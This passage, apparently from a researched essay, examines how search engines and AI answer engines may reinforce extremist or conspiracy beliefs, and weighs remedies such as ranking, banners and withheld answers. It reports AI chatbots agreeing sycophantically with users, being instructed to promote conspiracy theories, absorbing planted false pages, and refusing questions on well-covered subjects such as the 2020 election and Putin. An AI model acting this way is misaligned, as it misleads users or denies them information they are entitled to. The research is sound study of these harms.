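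Nobody can check what Google showed Dylann Roof. Court documents date his search only to around 2013, and no public archive keeps old search rankings, according to WGBH's *What happened when Dylann Roof asked Google for information about race* (2017), a report by the broadcaster NPR. Roof's phrase "the first website I came to" could mean the top result or just the first one he opened.

NPR tried the same phrase in December 2016 and January 2017. Typing "black on" brought up "black on white crime" as the top suggestion. The first five results included several white supremacist sites, and the first page also linked to a forum on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer. The Council of Conservative Citizens didn't appear. The first step in the chain therefore held for this phrase about three years after Roof's search, and probably held when he made it.

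It is much harder to establish whether the search caused Roof's beliefs. He told the FBI that "for some reason" reading about Martin made him type those words, so he may have come across the idea before he searched. The Anti-Defamation League reported that after Martin's death several hate groups were using inaccurate posts about crimes against white people as propaganda. About two years passed between the search and the murders, and psychiatrists who examined Roof disagreed about whether he had a psychotic disorder. Many other people must have searched for the same phrase, since popularity is one factor in Google's suggestions, and hardly any of them can have killed anyone. His case can't show whether searching made him dangerous or gave him arguments that he would have found elsewhere.

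### "Do your own research" in Virginia

*Searching for Alternative Facts*, by the sociologist Tripodi, examines how ordinary people use search to check political claims. Tripodi spent eight months with two Republican groups in Virginia, one for women and one for college students, during the 2017 election for governor, attending their meetings, Bible studies and barbecues and interviewing 30 people aged 18 to 70.

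The people Tripodi studied distrusted most of the press and preferred to compare its reports with original texts, such as a transcript of a speech. Tripodi calls this habit scriptural inference, because they had learned it from reading the Bible closely. They often said they needed to "do their own research", and everyone Tripodi asked to describe this research said they started with Google. Few understood how it ranked pages. Some thought the top results were the most popular or the most accurate, and one student, Silas, said of the first information on the page, "I'll assume it's true".

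The people Tripodi studied tended to search for exact phrases because they valued original wording, and Tripodi tested how this affected the results. During a dispute over American football players who knelt for the national anthem, "NFL ratings down" returned headlines about falling audiences, while "NFL ratings up" returned headlines about fans who still supported the league. Tripodi also tested an advertisement's accusation that Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate, had approved $1.4 million for a fake Chinese company. Searching for "Northam fake Chinese company" returned a local newspaper, articles about who was behind the advertisement and a fact-check. When Tripodi added "1.4 million" to the search, the results leaned Republican.

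One interview contains something close to the supposed chain of queries. Kayla, a college student, described reading an article, finding a fact that might change her opinion and then Googling that phrase as well. But she did this to check whether someone was deceiving her, and she also looked for people who disagreed. Another member, Sarah, said searches sometimes returned only what she had already read on Twitter. Tripodi writes that Sarah treated the lack of other views as support for her own.

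Tripodi acknowledges that the tests were limited. They show what one researcher saw rather than what the interviewees saw, and the fieldwork didn't include liberals. The interviewees were already conservative, so the study is better evidence that searching can maintain a political view than that it can create one. Several read widely, and one student turned to NPR for calmer coverage of breaking news. Tripodi writes that Google queries can also "help mold an extremist", but gives only Roof as an example.

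### What people see and what they choose

If search engines were steering people towards one side, people with different politics should see different results. Ronald Robertson, Christo Wilson, David Lazer and others tested this in a 2023 *Nature* study. During the American elections of 2018 and 2020, participants installed a browser extension that recorded which news sources appeared in their Google results (exposure) and which sources they went on to visit (engagement). A survey recorded their politics.

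*New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) describes a study of 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020. People's political leanings had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news appeared in their results, but a more consistent one with what they chose to follow. *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude* (Tech Policy Press), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that strong partisans on both sides visited more partisan and unreliable news than their search results had shown them. Strong Republicans visited more unreliable news than strong Democrats. The researchers thought Google contributed little to this compared with other routes, such as going directly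 to a favourite site.

These findings are evidence against the idea that Google tailors its results to people's politics, and weaker evidence against the idea that partisan wording traps people in partisan results. The participants typed their own queries, so any partisan vocabulary they used could have affected their results, but on average it made little difference.

An average can hide a rare but serious effect, though. If search radicalised one user in 10,000, a sample of 418 people would have only about a 4% chance of including such a user. The researchers point out that some participants saw highly partisan and unreliable news, and that even limited exposure can do substantial harm. One of them, Katherine Ognyanova, says in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings don't let platforms like Google "off the hook".

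The *Nature* study is also compatible with the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, in which searching for information about false articles made people more likely to believe them. Most searches have nothing to do with a false story, so bad results can be rare overall but common among people checking one.

### From a narrow search to a changed belief

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) measured whether search results changed people's minds, which the *Nature* study did not. Its 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, mostly used mild subjects, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, on which people might be willing to change their minds.

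Researchers first asked people what they believed about a subject and what they would type to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way, and these tended to match what the person already believed. The correlations between belief and search term were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match. When people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm their beliefs, which suggests that most didn't set out to find agreement.

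To test the effect of such searches, Leung and Urminsky assigned people search terms at random. For example, one group searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and another for "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their search terms on all six subjects. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations (fairly small) for future crime rates to 1.39 (very large) for nuclear energy. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. In a follow-up test on caffeine, everyone saw the same balanced results, whichever term they thought had produced them. The difference disappeared, so people's beliefs had changed because of the results and not the wording of the search terms.

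These searches could also affect what people did. Among Dutch students, 52% of those who searched for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks. Choosing a drink is very different from joining a violent movement, so this result may not apply to radicalisation.

In one study that comes close to testing a chain of searches, Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 participants to search a second time, to see whether they would notice and correct for a one-sided first search. The final beliefs of people who searched twice were tied to their original beliefs at least as closely as the final beliefs of people who searched once. The second search didn't broaden people's views, but the study doesn't show that it made them more extreme.

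| Evidence | Exposure | Belief | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof's own account | One phrase and one website, which nobody can check | His own description | Nine murders |
| Tripodi | The researcher's own test searches | Interviews with people who were already conservative | Not studied |
| The *Nature* study | News in real search results, and visits to news sites | Not measured after searching | Not studied |
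| Aslett and colleagues | Results recorded in one experiment | Whether people thought an article was true | Not studied |
| Leung and Urminsky | Results for assigned or chosen terms | Ratings after searching | Not studied |

Only the first row of the table includes violence, and it also has the weakest evidence about exposure and belief. The experiments give good reason to think that one-sided results can shift beliefs in the short term. Leung and Urminsky caution that their findings may not apply to people with strong views, who may resist changing them. The studies are therefore less relevant to committed extremists, but perhaps more relevant to someone who is curious and undecided.

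### Loaded questions to an answer engine

An answer engine could break the chain at its first step by disputing what the question assumes. Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam tested how often Google's AI Overviews do this, and summarised their findings in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026). They compared the "chemtrails" theory, which dates from the 1990s and claims that the trails behind aircraft are part of a programme to change the weather or climate, with the newer theory that 15-minute cities are a plot to control residents.

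The researchers took some of their queries from online forums and Google Trends. Some queries used a believer's vocabulary, such as "15 minute city segregation", and others were neutral, such as "15-minute cities". Over a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google results, including the Overviews and the pages they cited.

Queries in a believer's vocabulary produced noticeably different Overviews, especially when the queries involved less familiar parts of a theory. Most of these Overviews rejected the conspiracy theory, but often did little more than call it misinformation. The researchers argue that people need factual and logical reasons to reject a theory. Of the Overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, as in the earlier example about smart cities and control. Overviews on chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy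 theory. Researchers criticised Google's chemtrail results in 2015 and the company then demoted some of them, so it has had longer to deal with that theory.

This supports the claim that a movement's vocabulary affects the answer, and Google more or less agrees. It told The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research, that Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". But the study doesn't show that written answers are worse than lists of links. The conspiratorial searches also returned links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, which come without even a cursory correction. The study didn't measure how the answers or links affected readers.

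In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked several chatbots about conspiracy theories and concluded that their safeguards were selective. Companies seemed to pay particular attention to theories connected with national traumas, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, or with well-established political issues. An emerging movement may therefore benefit because little has been written against its vocabulary and companies haven't yet prepared for it. Even so, Guerra and colleagues' planted pages appeared least often for loaded queries.

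Leung and Urminsky also tested whether a written answer reduces the effect of narrow wording. They showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to the one-sided terms from the earlier experiments. The answers mentioned the opposing view, but people's beliefs still moved in the direction of the wording. The difference was about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy. With Google, it had been about the same for gas prices, smaller for crime rates and much larger for nuclear energy. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments and the model was GPT-3.5, now very old. The results still suggest that mentioning the other side isn't enough to cancel out a one-sided question.

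Microsoft's Bing, in a version that used GPT-4, sometimes replaced a user's one-sided wording with neutral terms in its hidden searches. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". But Bing didn't do this consistently, and the effect of wording reappeared when Leung and Urminsky tested it with queries about caffeine.

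They also built two chatbots, one that gave the most relevant answer and one that gave a balanced answer of about the same length. The 793 participants wrote their own questions about how age affects mental ability. Those who got balanced answers ended up with a more positive view of ageing, and rated the answers just as useful and relevant. The study didn't test whether this more positive view was more accurate.

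Balance can also do harm, as when an Overview treats a conspiracy theory as one side of a debate. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results could expose some people to more misinformation on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace. An engine should broaden its answer when a question is disputed and there is evidence on several sides. If the question assumes something false, the engine needs to say so and explain why.

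### When the engine argues back

Under the right conditions, a chatbot can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory by discussing it with them at length. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to persuade them otherwise. A control group discussed something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

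A results page can't respond to a person's particular reasons, so this is strong evidence for the safeguards view. But the model had instructions to change people's minds, which an ordinary answer engine doesn't have. A believer also has to be willing to have the conversation.

In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported further experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. It was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories. Whether a model increases or reduces belief therefore depends on what the company or user has told it to do, and on whether it keeps to the facts.

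### Agreement and memory in place of new queries

On a search engine, a person who wants to go further into a theory has to learn new phrases and type them. On an answer engine, the person can go further without learning them, because the model reads the earlier questions and answers before it writes its next reply. Suppose a person asks why the council wants to confine residents to 15-minute cities, and the engine accepts the premise. If the person then asks "When does it start here?", the engine will interpret the question in light of the false premise, even though the question contains no loaded words.

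A correction stays in the conversation in the same way. If the first answer explains that 15-minute cities don't restrict anyone's movement, later answers can build on that. The effect depends on how readily the engine agrees with its user. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and it can develop when companies train models to produce answers that people rate highly, because people often like being told they are right. Some products also store facts about their users between conversations, so a belief someone mentioned in March could influence an answer in June.

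An early experiment suggests that conversation makes people search more selectively. *Generative Echo Chamber?*, published in 2024 by Nikhil Sharma, Q. Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao, compared conversational search with ordinary web search on controversial subjects. People asked more questions that favoured their existing views with the conversational system, and this bias grew when the researchers made the system agree with users' views. The tested systems are several generations old, but the bias came from the users as well as the model.

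There is also some evidence that memory makes models more agreeable. Shomik Jain and colleagues, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested how models replied with and without this context. The models tended to agree more when they had it, and stored profiles of the user produced the largest increases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. The company said memory had made the problem worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

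None of this shows that answer engines lead people into extremism. Jain and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not what the 38 people came to believe, and agreeing too readily with somebody's business plan is different from endorsing a racist theory. Companies may also train their models to resist conspiracy theories while leaving them too agreeable about everything else. But a model that agrees with users and remembers what they said could have the same effect as the chain of queries, even if the user's search terms were ordinary. An audit that asks each loaded question once, in a new conversation, would miss this.

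### Tracing a phrase from one search to the next

Hardly any research has examined the link between one query and the next, although the whole claim depends on it. Researchers could use a browser extension like the one in the *Nature* study to record which phrases people see for the first time in their search results, and whether they later search for them. They could then compare phrases on pages people opened with phrases on similar pages they ignored. If people seldom adopt a movement's phrases, the claim fails at that step. If they do adopt them, researchers would still need to test whether the results become less reliable and whether people's answers in repeated surveys become more extreme.

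For answer engines, the extension would have to record whole conversations. A company could also randomly assign some users to an engine that explains what is wrong with a false premise and others to its usual engine, with memory on for half of each group. Surveys several months later would show whether any difference in belief lasts. Leung and Urminsky showed with their chatbots that part of this is practical, but they measured beliefs after a single answer.

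Violence is too rare for an experiment of this kind, and deliberately pushing people towards it would be indefensible. Researchers could instead compare the search histories of convicted attackers with those of people of similar age and background who had searched for the same phrases. This would show what else the attackers searched for, and whether they became interested in violence before or after they picked up the movement's vocabulary. Search companies hold these records, but the histories are so private that researchers would need strict legal safeguards to use them.

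## Ranking changes, warnings and withheld answers

Search companies can't stop people from typing a movement's slogans, so most of their remedies change what people get back. They can rank poor pages lower, put a warning above the results or encourage others to publish better pages. A company with an answer engine can also withhold an answer.

### Ranking poor sources lower

Search engines estimate both how reliable a page is and how well it matches the query, and companies can give reliability more weight when mistakes would be harmful. According to openparliament.ca, Google told Canada's parliament that it puts authority ahead of relevance and popularity for news queries, especially in a crisis. It also sets a higher standard for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, such as those about health. Under its content policies, Google may demote a whole site if it finds many violations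 there.

Some of the best evidence that this works comes from *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025), which compared search engines on LGBTIQ+ subjects. It counted results from sites that NewsGuard scores below 60 out of 100, its threshold for trustworthiness. An average first page had 0.1 such results on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek, a small British engine. Unreliable pages on these subjects clearly existed, and Bing and Google kept nearly all of them off the first page. Some of the difference may come from indexing rather than ranking, since Mojeek's index is much smaller than Google's.

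Ranking can only reorder pages that exist. If one seller wrote every page about a supplement, the seller's pages will still come first even if the engine demotes all of them.

Google's newest account of how ranking carries over to written answers is *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, from November 2026. Schwartz (2026) quotes from it in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, Google checks that its ranked results are relevant and gives the model snippets from them. The model may run more searches. It then writes the response and links to pages that support it, a step Google calls corroboration.

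Corroboration usually means confirmation from an independent source, but by this description a page can corroborate an answer that the model took from that same page. The seller's page for Ulvexa, the invented supplement, could therefore corroborate an answer based on its own claims. Relying on snippets may also explain some of the lost context in earlier examples, because a short extract can easily leave out the sign that a page is a joke.

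Written answers also draw on different pages from those in the search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found large differences between the two and concluded that answer engines would benefit niche sites at the expense of established ones. It recommends relying more on popular and reputable sources, and notes that Yandex appears to write its summaries from its own top five results. This approach depends on the quality of the ranking, and Yandex puts nearly two untrustworthy sites on an average first page. The case for limiting Google's answers to its top results is weak, because Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites missing from the first page were slightly more credible than the other cited sites.

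Google promises better sources for health queries and, for many of them, advice to consult an expert. But Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, a review of how well the AI features suit children, found that they gave forums and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions and peer-reviewed research. Google restricted Overviews on some health searches in January 2026 after an investigation by The Guardian, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Overviews*. Google's higher standard for health answers had evidently not been enough for those searches.

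Google has also changed how it treats forums. After the glue advice in 2024, it limited the use of posts by ordinary users where they could mislead. PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google announced its AI answers would show more first-hand views from public discussions. These policies are compatible because first-hand accounts are sometimes the better source. An iguana owner's account of heating bills, for example, may be more useful than a pet shop's. But if Google includes more forum posts, it will also have to filter out more jokes.

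Rules against spam are easier to apply to answer engines. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI-written responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) lists among them a policy against "scaled content abuse", which is publishing pages in bulk to manipulate rankings. That policy gives Google a clear reason to act against something like the Pravda network, but it wouldn't help much against a single article about hot dogs on a reporter's own site.

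### Google's warning banners

Google has used three kinds of warning banner above its ordinary results. Since 2020, it has told some people that there aren't many great matches for their search. In 2021 it added a banner for results that are changing quickly, and in 2022 it added one for when it doubts the overall quality of the results. The 2022 banner, which reads "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search", is the most relevant to misinformation.

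Google has published little about when the banners appear, so Robertson and colleagues set out to measure it. They collected about four million social media posts that linked to a page of search results, which gave them 1.4 million different queries on subjects from cricket to vaccines. They ran every query on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

About 1% of the queries produced a banner. Nearly all the banners were about poor matches, and most appeared for long queries. The banner for changing results appeared for two queries in each of the first two waves and ten in the third. The low-quality banner appeared for 301 queries in the first wave, or about one in 4,800, and had disappeared by the third.

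| Wave | Queries with a low-quality banner | Results pages with a low average quality score | Results pages the researchers' model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0.021% | 0.83% | 1.16% |
| March 2024 | 0.015% | 0.72% | 0.44% |
| September 2024 | None | 0.63% | 0.72% |

When low-quality banners did appear, they were in sensible places. They were more likely on results pages with unreliable sites and for queries that contained conspiracy theorists' vocabulary. But the same query did not always produce a banner. In June 2024, the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times at intervals of roughly four hours. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 166 never did, 90 sometimes did and five returned no results. "Mrna prions", which brought up anti-vaccine pages, had a banner in 56 of the 73 rounds. *The Quiet Disappearance of Google's Low Quality Content Advisory Banners*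 (Williams, 2025) shows two searches, hours apart, for "vril lizard", a mythical creature said to control politicians' minds. Only one of the searches had a banner.

The banner was also easy to bypass. Adding "site:" and a web address to a query limits the results to that site, and no such query produced a low-quality banner. People were sharing these queries, for example "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com", which returns pages only from a site with a quality score of zero. Google has said it respects users' choice to look for low-quality content. That makes sense for someone who typed the restriction, but a person who clicks a shared link may not realise that it filters the results.

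### How common data voids are

Robertson and colleagues also estimated how many voids Google had missed. They trained a model on the results pages that had low-quality banners and used it to look for similar pages. In the first wave it flagged 58 times as many pages as Google had, and in the second 29 times as many.

Those multiples are less certain than they look. One page in four had a banner in the data used to test the model, compared with one in thousands in the full collection. When banners are that rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged just 1% of pages without banners, those mistakes would make up most of the pages it flagged in the first wave. Two people checked only its 20 most confident predictions by hand.

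A simpler measure supports the general finding, though. Robertson and colleagues averaged published quality scores for the sites on each page and counted the pages that scored 0.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 0.63% and 0.83% of queries returned such a page, depending on the wave. But fewer than a fifth of the pages with Google's banner scored that low, so Google must also have been judging something else.

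Robertson and colleagues roughly estimate that people reach 38.5 million low-quality voids a day on Google, assuming five billion daily searches. At Google's current volume of about five trillion searches a year, the same rate would give more than 100 million a day. Neither figure is reliable, because the queries came from social media posts, which included attempts to send people to bad results, and each query counted once however many people typed it. The researchers think the rate could also be too low, because most of the queries were in English and few concerned conspiracy theories. The best available figure for how often a search leads to a low-quality void is under 1%, but it describes queries that people shared rather than queries in general.

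### Whether the banners have come back

Google stopped showing low-quality banners without announcing it. Williams noticed in August 2024 that none appeared, even on several computers in different American states. Google had updated its ranking that month, but the evidence suggests that better results didn't make the banners unnecessary. Among queries that had a banner in both of the first two waves, average result quality was 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September. The change came a few months before a presidential election, and the researchers couldn't find out why Google had made it.

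There is no good evidence that the banners have returned. Google's help page *Reliable results on Search* still described the banner in August 2026, but a company can leave a help page online long after turning a feature off. Google also named such advisories in a September 2025 report under the EU's code of practice on disinformation, but it copied parts of that report from earlier ones. Rerunning the 301 queries would take an afternoon and probably settle the question.

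Google still shows other notices above its results on subjects it has prepared for. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) describes boxes on public health, suicide, child exploitation and elections. Google decides when to show them using keyword lists and software trained to recognise what a person is looking for. The box on child abuse material dates from 2013 and covers 21 regions. This method suits known dangers, for which a company can write the text and find a local helpline in advance, but it can't do much about a newly invented phrase.

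### What a warning does to readers

A warning can reduce the influence of biased results without removing it. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) gave people search results about an election, ranked to favour one candidate. Without a warning, the ranking shifted voting preferences by 39%. An alert about the bias cut the shift to 22%, and a more detailed alert cut it to 14%. People who saw an alert also opened more of the lower results. The effect was eliminated only when the results alternated between the two candidates, which suggests that changing the ranking works better than warning about it.

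Warnings can also make people doubt good pages. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results, but warning banners may backfire*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) tested banners on searches about COVID and found that one about unreliable sources lowered trust in accurate results. Robertson and colleagues call the effect small and still think the research as a whole favours banners. The wording of Google's banner makes the problem more likely, because it applies to the whole page and doesn't identify the results that Google doubts.

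On an answer engine, a warning above the whole answer would have the same weakness, because most of the claims in an answer are usually sound. Google already tells users that AI responses may include mistakes, but it shows that notice whether the engine found a hundred good pages or one bad one, so users can't tell from it which answers are poorly supported. The engine could do better by putting a warning next to the claim it applies to. For example, it could write "Only the seller's own website mentions this supplement", so that a parent would know what is wrong without having to doubt the rest of the answer.

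Engines can already write such sentences, but they don't do it often enough. Guerra and colleagues planted pages, and only about a quarter of the answers shaped by those pages included any warning. Alyukov and colleagues wanted search engines to pass their banners on to chatbots, which a company can't do if it has switched the banners off.

### Source labels in written answers

In 2026, Google chose to show more about who is behind a link instead of warning about its quality. In May, it promised users more context before they click. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in October Google added more links within the text of AI answers and began testing clickable names of creators and publishers in video results. On the lost-cues view, these changes are improvements because they restore some of the information a results page provides.

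Google also lets people choose publishers they trust, and now marks those publishers as "Preferred" in AI Overviews and AI Mode. According to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*, the label seems to appear only when someone hovers over the sources or looks at the panel of links. Google says people are twice as likely to click a preferred source as an ordinary link, though that may be mostly because they already liked that publisher.

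A "Preferred" label reflects the user's taste and doesn't measure accuracy. Someone who trusts a conspiracy site can choose it and then see a reassuring label beside its name. The label is also least useful in a data void, where the user's chosen publishers are unlikely to have written anything. An empty panel might be a good warning if Google pointed it out, for instance with a note that none of the user's preferred sources covers the subject.

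### Filling voids in advance

A data void closes when somebody publishes reliable pages that match the query, but it is hard to know which of countless phrases to write about. Search companies are best placed to identify them, since they can see which queries are becoming popular and how poor the results are. Google used a tool called Question Hub, which it has since closed, to tell publishers in countries such as India and Nigeria what people were asking without finding good answers.

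Outsiders can find some of these phrases too. The posts that Robertson and colleagues collected are search directives, and a library or fact-checking group could watch for new ones and check what the searches return. Robertson and colleagues also mention "dredge words", queries for which unreliable sites rank highly.

Some types of void are easier to fill than others. Historians can write a page that answers "Did the Holocaust happen?" at any time, and an editor can add a disputed phrase to an existing article about the same subject so that searches for either name lead to it. But nobody could have prepared pages about the Sutherland Springs shooting, because it was unexpected.

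This remedy should transfer well to answer engines. The best evidence comes from Guerra and colleagues, who planted false pages. Most of the invented claims they put on sites the engines could find reached at least one answer. An honest publisher can get accurate information into answers the same way. If a poisons centre posted a page stating that no trial had ever tested Ulvexa, few other pages would compete with it for a place in the answer. Established sites did best in those tests, so hospitals, newspapers and universities are better placed to do this than a new fact-checking site.

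But Makhortykh and colleagues suspected that models sometimes repeat a claim from a debunking and leave out the correction when they write an answer. Since Google gives the model snippets, a publisher would be wise to put the correction in the same sentence as the claim. "No hot dog contest took place in South Dakota" is harder to misquote than a paragraph that recounts the whole story and corrects it only at the end.

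Nobody seems to have directly tested filling data voids with accurate pages, though this raises fewer ethical problems than planting false ones. A group of libraries could list 200 phrases with poor coverage, write accurate pages for a random half, and ask several engines about all 200 before and after. This would also show how many pages it takes to fill a void, which the supply view does not specify.

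### What Google withholds

An answer engine can decline to answer when its answer might be bad. Search engines have seldom withheld results, but Google tried something similar before it launched its first banner in 2020. For some searches, it hid the results behind a message that they didn't "seem very relevant", with a button to see them anyway. Search Engine Journal reports that Google responded only after the marketing software company SEMRush tweeted about the message. Google's Danny Sullivan then said that the experiment was "overtriggering", or hiding results too often. Search Engine Roundtable's *After Testing; Google Launches Search Tips For Queries* (2020) reports that the version Google released showed the message above the results.

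Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) lists several kinds of query for which the company tries to withhold an AI Overview, including those on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and uncommon or nonsensical searches that lead to data voids. Google also tries to keep satire and misleading content out of the Overviews it does show. In AI Mode, it aims to return links when a query suggests that someone may be thinking of self-harm.

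Google's promise about news has weakened. In May 2024, after the advice about rocks and glue, Google said it aimed not to show Overviews for "hard news topics". In March 2025, it said only that Overviews "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories. By May 2025 it had removed that sentence, along with a similar one about AI Mode. The removal doesn't prove that the practice changed, and in October 2026 Google was extending carousels of links for developing topics to more countries. But Google no longer states the 2024 aim, and breaking news is the type of void in which planted pages did best.

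The other promises are hard to check from outside Google. In 2024 Google said it had built better ways to detect nonsensical queries, but a year later it was explaining invented sayings about badgers. A missing Overview doesn't show that Google was being careful. TechWyse's *Google Confirms AI Overviews Are Reduced When User Engagement Is Low* reports that Google also shows fewer Overviews where people ignore them. That rule doesn't protect against interesting falsehoods, which people may click on.

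### The cost of withholding

Withholding has a cost because voids are rare and no detector is perfect. Suppose an answer engine receives 10,000 queries, of which 100 lead to data voids. Its detector catches 90% of the voids and wrongly flags 5% of the other queries:

- voids withheld: 90% of 100 = 90
- other answers withheld: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- all answers withheld: 90 + 495 = 585
- share of withheld answers that were voids: 90 ÷ 585 = 15%

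The detector sounds good, but about 85% of the people who get no answer asked about something the web covers well, and ten of the voids still get an answer. Catching more voids would barely change the 15%. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal:

| Other queries wrongly flagged | Answers withheld | Share that were voids |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% |

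This may be why Google seemed reluctant to show its low-quality banner. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Google worried more about showing unnecessary warnings than about failing to show needed ones.

A false alarm does less harm in a search engine than in a chatbot. Someone who loses an Overview still has a list of links and is no worse off than searchers were before 2024, while someone whose chatbot refuses to answer may have nothing. This would justify a stricter detector for Google's Overviews than for a product that offers only written answers.

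Withholding an answer also sends people back to the results page, which still lists the poor material. The parent who gets no Overview about Ulvexa will find the seller's pages at the top of the list. That is an improvement if the parent notices that every link leads to the same seller. The experiments by Aslett and colleagues suggest that many people won't notice, since searching made participants more likely to believe false articles. Withholding therefore works best together with a warning, but Google appears to have dropped its low-quality banner.

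A short answer that describes the search could avoid much of this loss. The engine could report, for example, that it found three pages, all from one company, and no independent test. A user loses some convenience if the detector is wrong, but can ask again. When the detector is right, the user learns the most important fact about the subject, which a blank space wouldn't reveal.

### When a refusal creates a void

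Companies sometimes withhold answers because a subject is politically awkward, even when good sources are plentiful. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Wired found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot wouldn't say who had won in 2020. Reliable pages on that question are abundant, so refusing to answer doesn't protect users from a data void. A user who already suspected fraud might even take the refusal as a hint that the result was in doubt.

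Other companies found ways to be cautious without refusing. OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials, and people who asked for results to the Associated Press and Reuters. Perplexity opened an election hub that drew on a selected set of sources. Selecting sources worked for an American election because the date was known in advance and good sources were available. It would be harder for an unexpected event, such as a coup in a country with one independent newspaper.

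*The Silence of the LLMs*, by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, gives the clearest evidence of the harm. They asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google's search engine had the information. Its refusals broadly matched the censorship instructions that leaked Yandex data attributes to the Russian authorities. Nobody has shown that Google meant to follow those instructions, and a crude rule for questions about politically sensitive leaders could have had the same effect.

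For a Russian speaker who relied on Bard, the refusals created a void on a subject that thousands of reliable pages cover. Bard refused less often when asked about the Kremlin's opponents, but it was more likely than the other chatbots to make false claims about them. A reader could therefore get false information about Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader, and no answer about Putin. Google has replaced its models many times since, so these findings describe 2023 better than 2026. But an audit would still miss refusals like these if it counted only false answers or tested only in English.

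## Complaints, courts and outside audits

Google stopped showing its banner for low-quality results without announcing the change, so users may not notice when a company drops its own remedy. People outside the company can complain, sue or run their own tests, and regulators can demand information.

### Complaints about text that keeps changing

The oldest outside remedy is notice and removal, in which someone reports a harmful suggestion or link and the company checks it and takes it down. This works because a suggestion is the same text for everyone and a page has a web address, so the company can add either to a block list. The person who complained can then repeat the search to see whether it is gone. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, people in the EU have been able to get some links removed from the results for their own names by asking the search company.

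Like a follow-up suggestion, a claim in a written answer has no fixed wording to block, because the engine seldom phrases it the same way twice. The company could switch off answers for the exact query, but a slightly different query might bring the claim back. Removing source pages helps only if one of them contains the claim. The person who complained can't easily tell whether a fix has worked, because the engine could answer correctly once and still repeat the false claim later.

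The company therefore has to suppress a claim however it is worded. It could keep a file of disputed claims and have the model check new answers against it, but somebody would still have to decide who was right.

### Who is responsible for a suggestion

Courts faced a simpler version of this problem with autocomplete, where users supply the words but the company's software chooses which to show. In 2009, Paris courts ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" (scam or fraud) beside the name of Direct Energie, an electricity supplier. An appeal court also ruled against Google in a later case, over the suggestion "escroc" (crook) beside the name of the insurer Lyonnaise de Garantie. But France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that ruling in February 2013. It reasoned that the suggestions came from an automatic process, so Google had not intended to say anything.

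Three months later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a businessman whose name Google completed with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). It held that Google was in principle responsible, because Google's own program processed users' searches and formed the combinations. To limit this responsibility, the court generally required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation. Unlike the French test, which depends on intention and is therefore hard to establish for any software, the German test depends on control.

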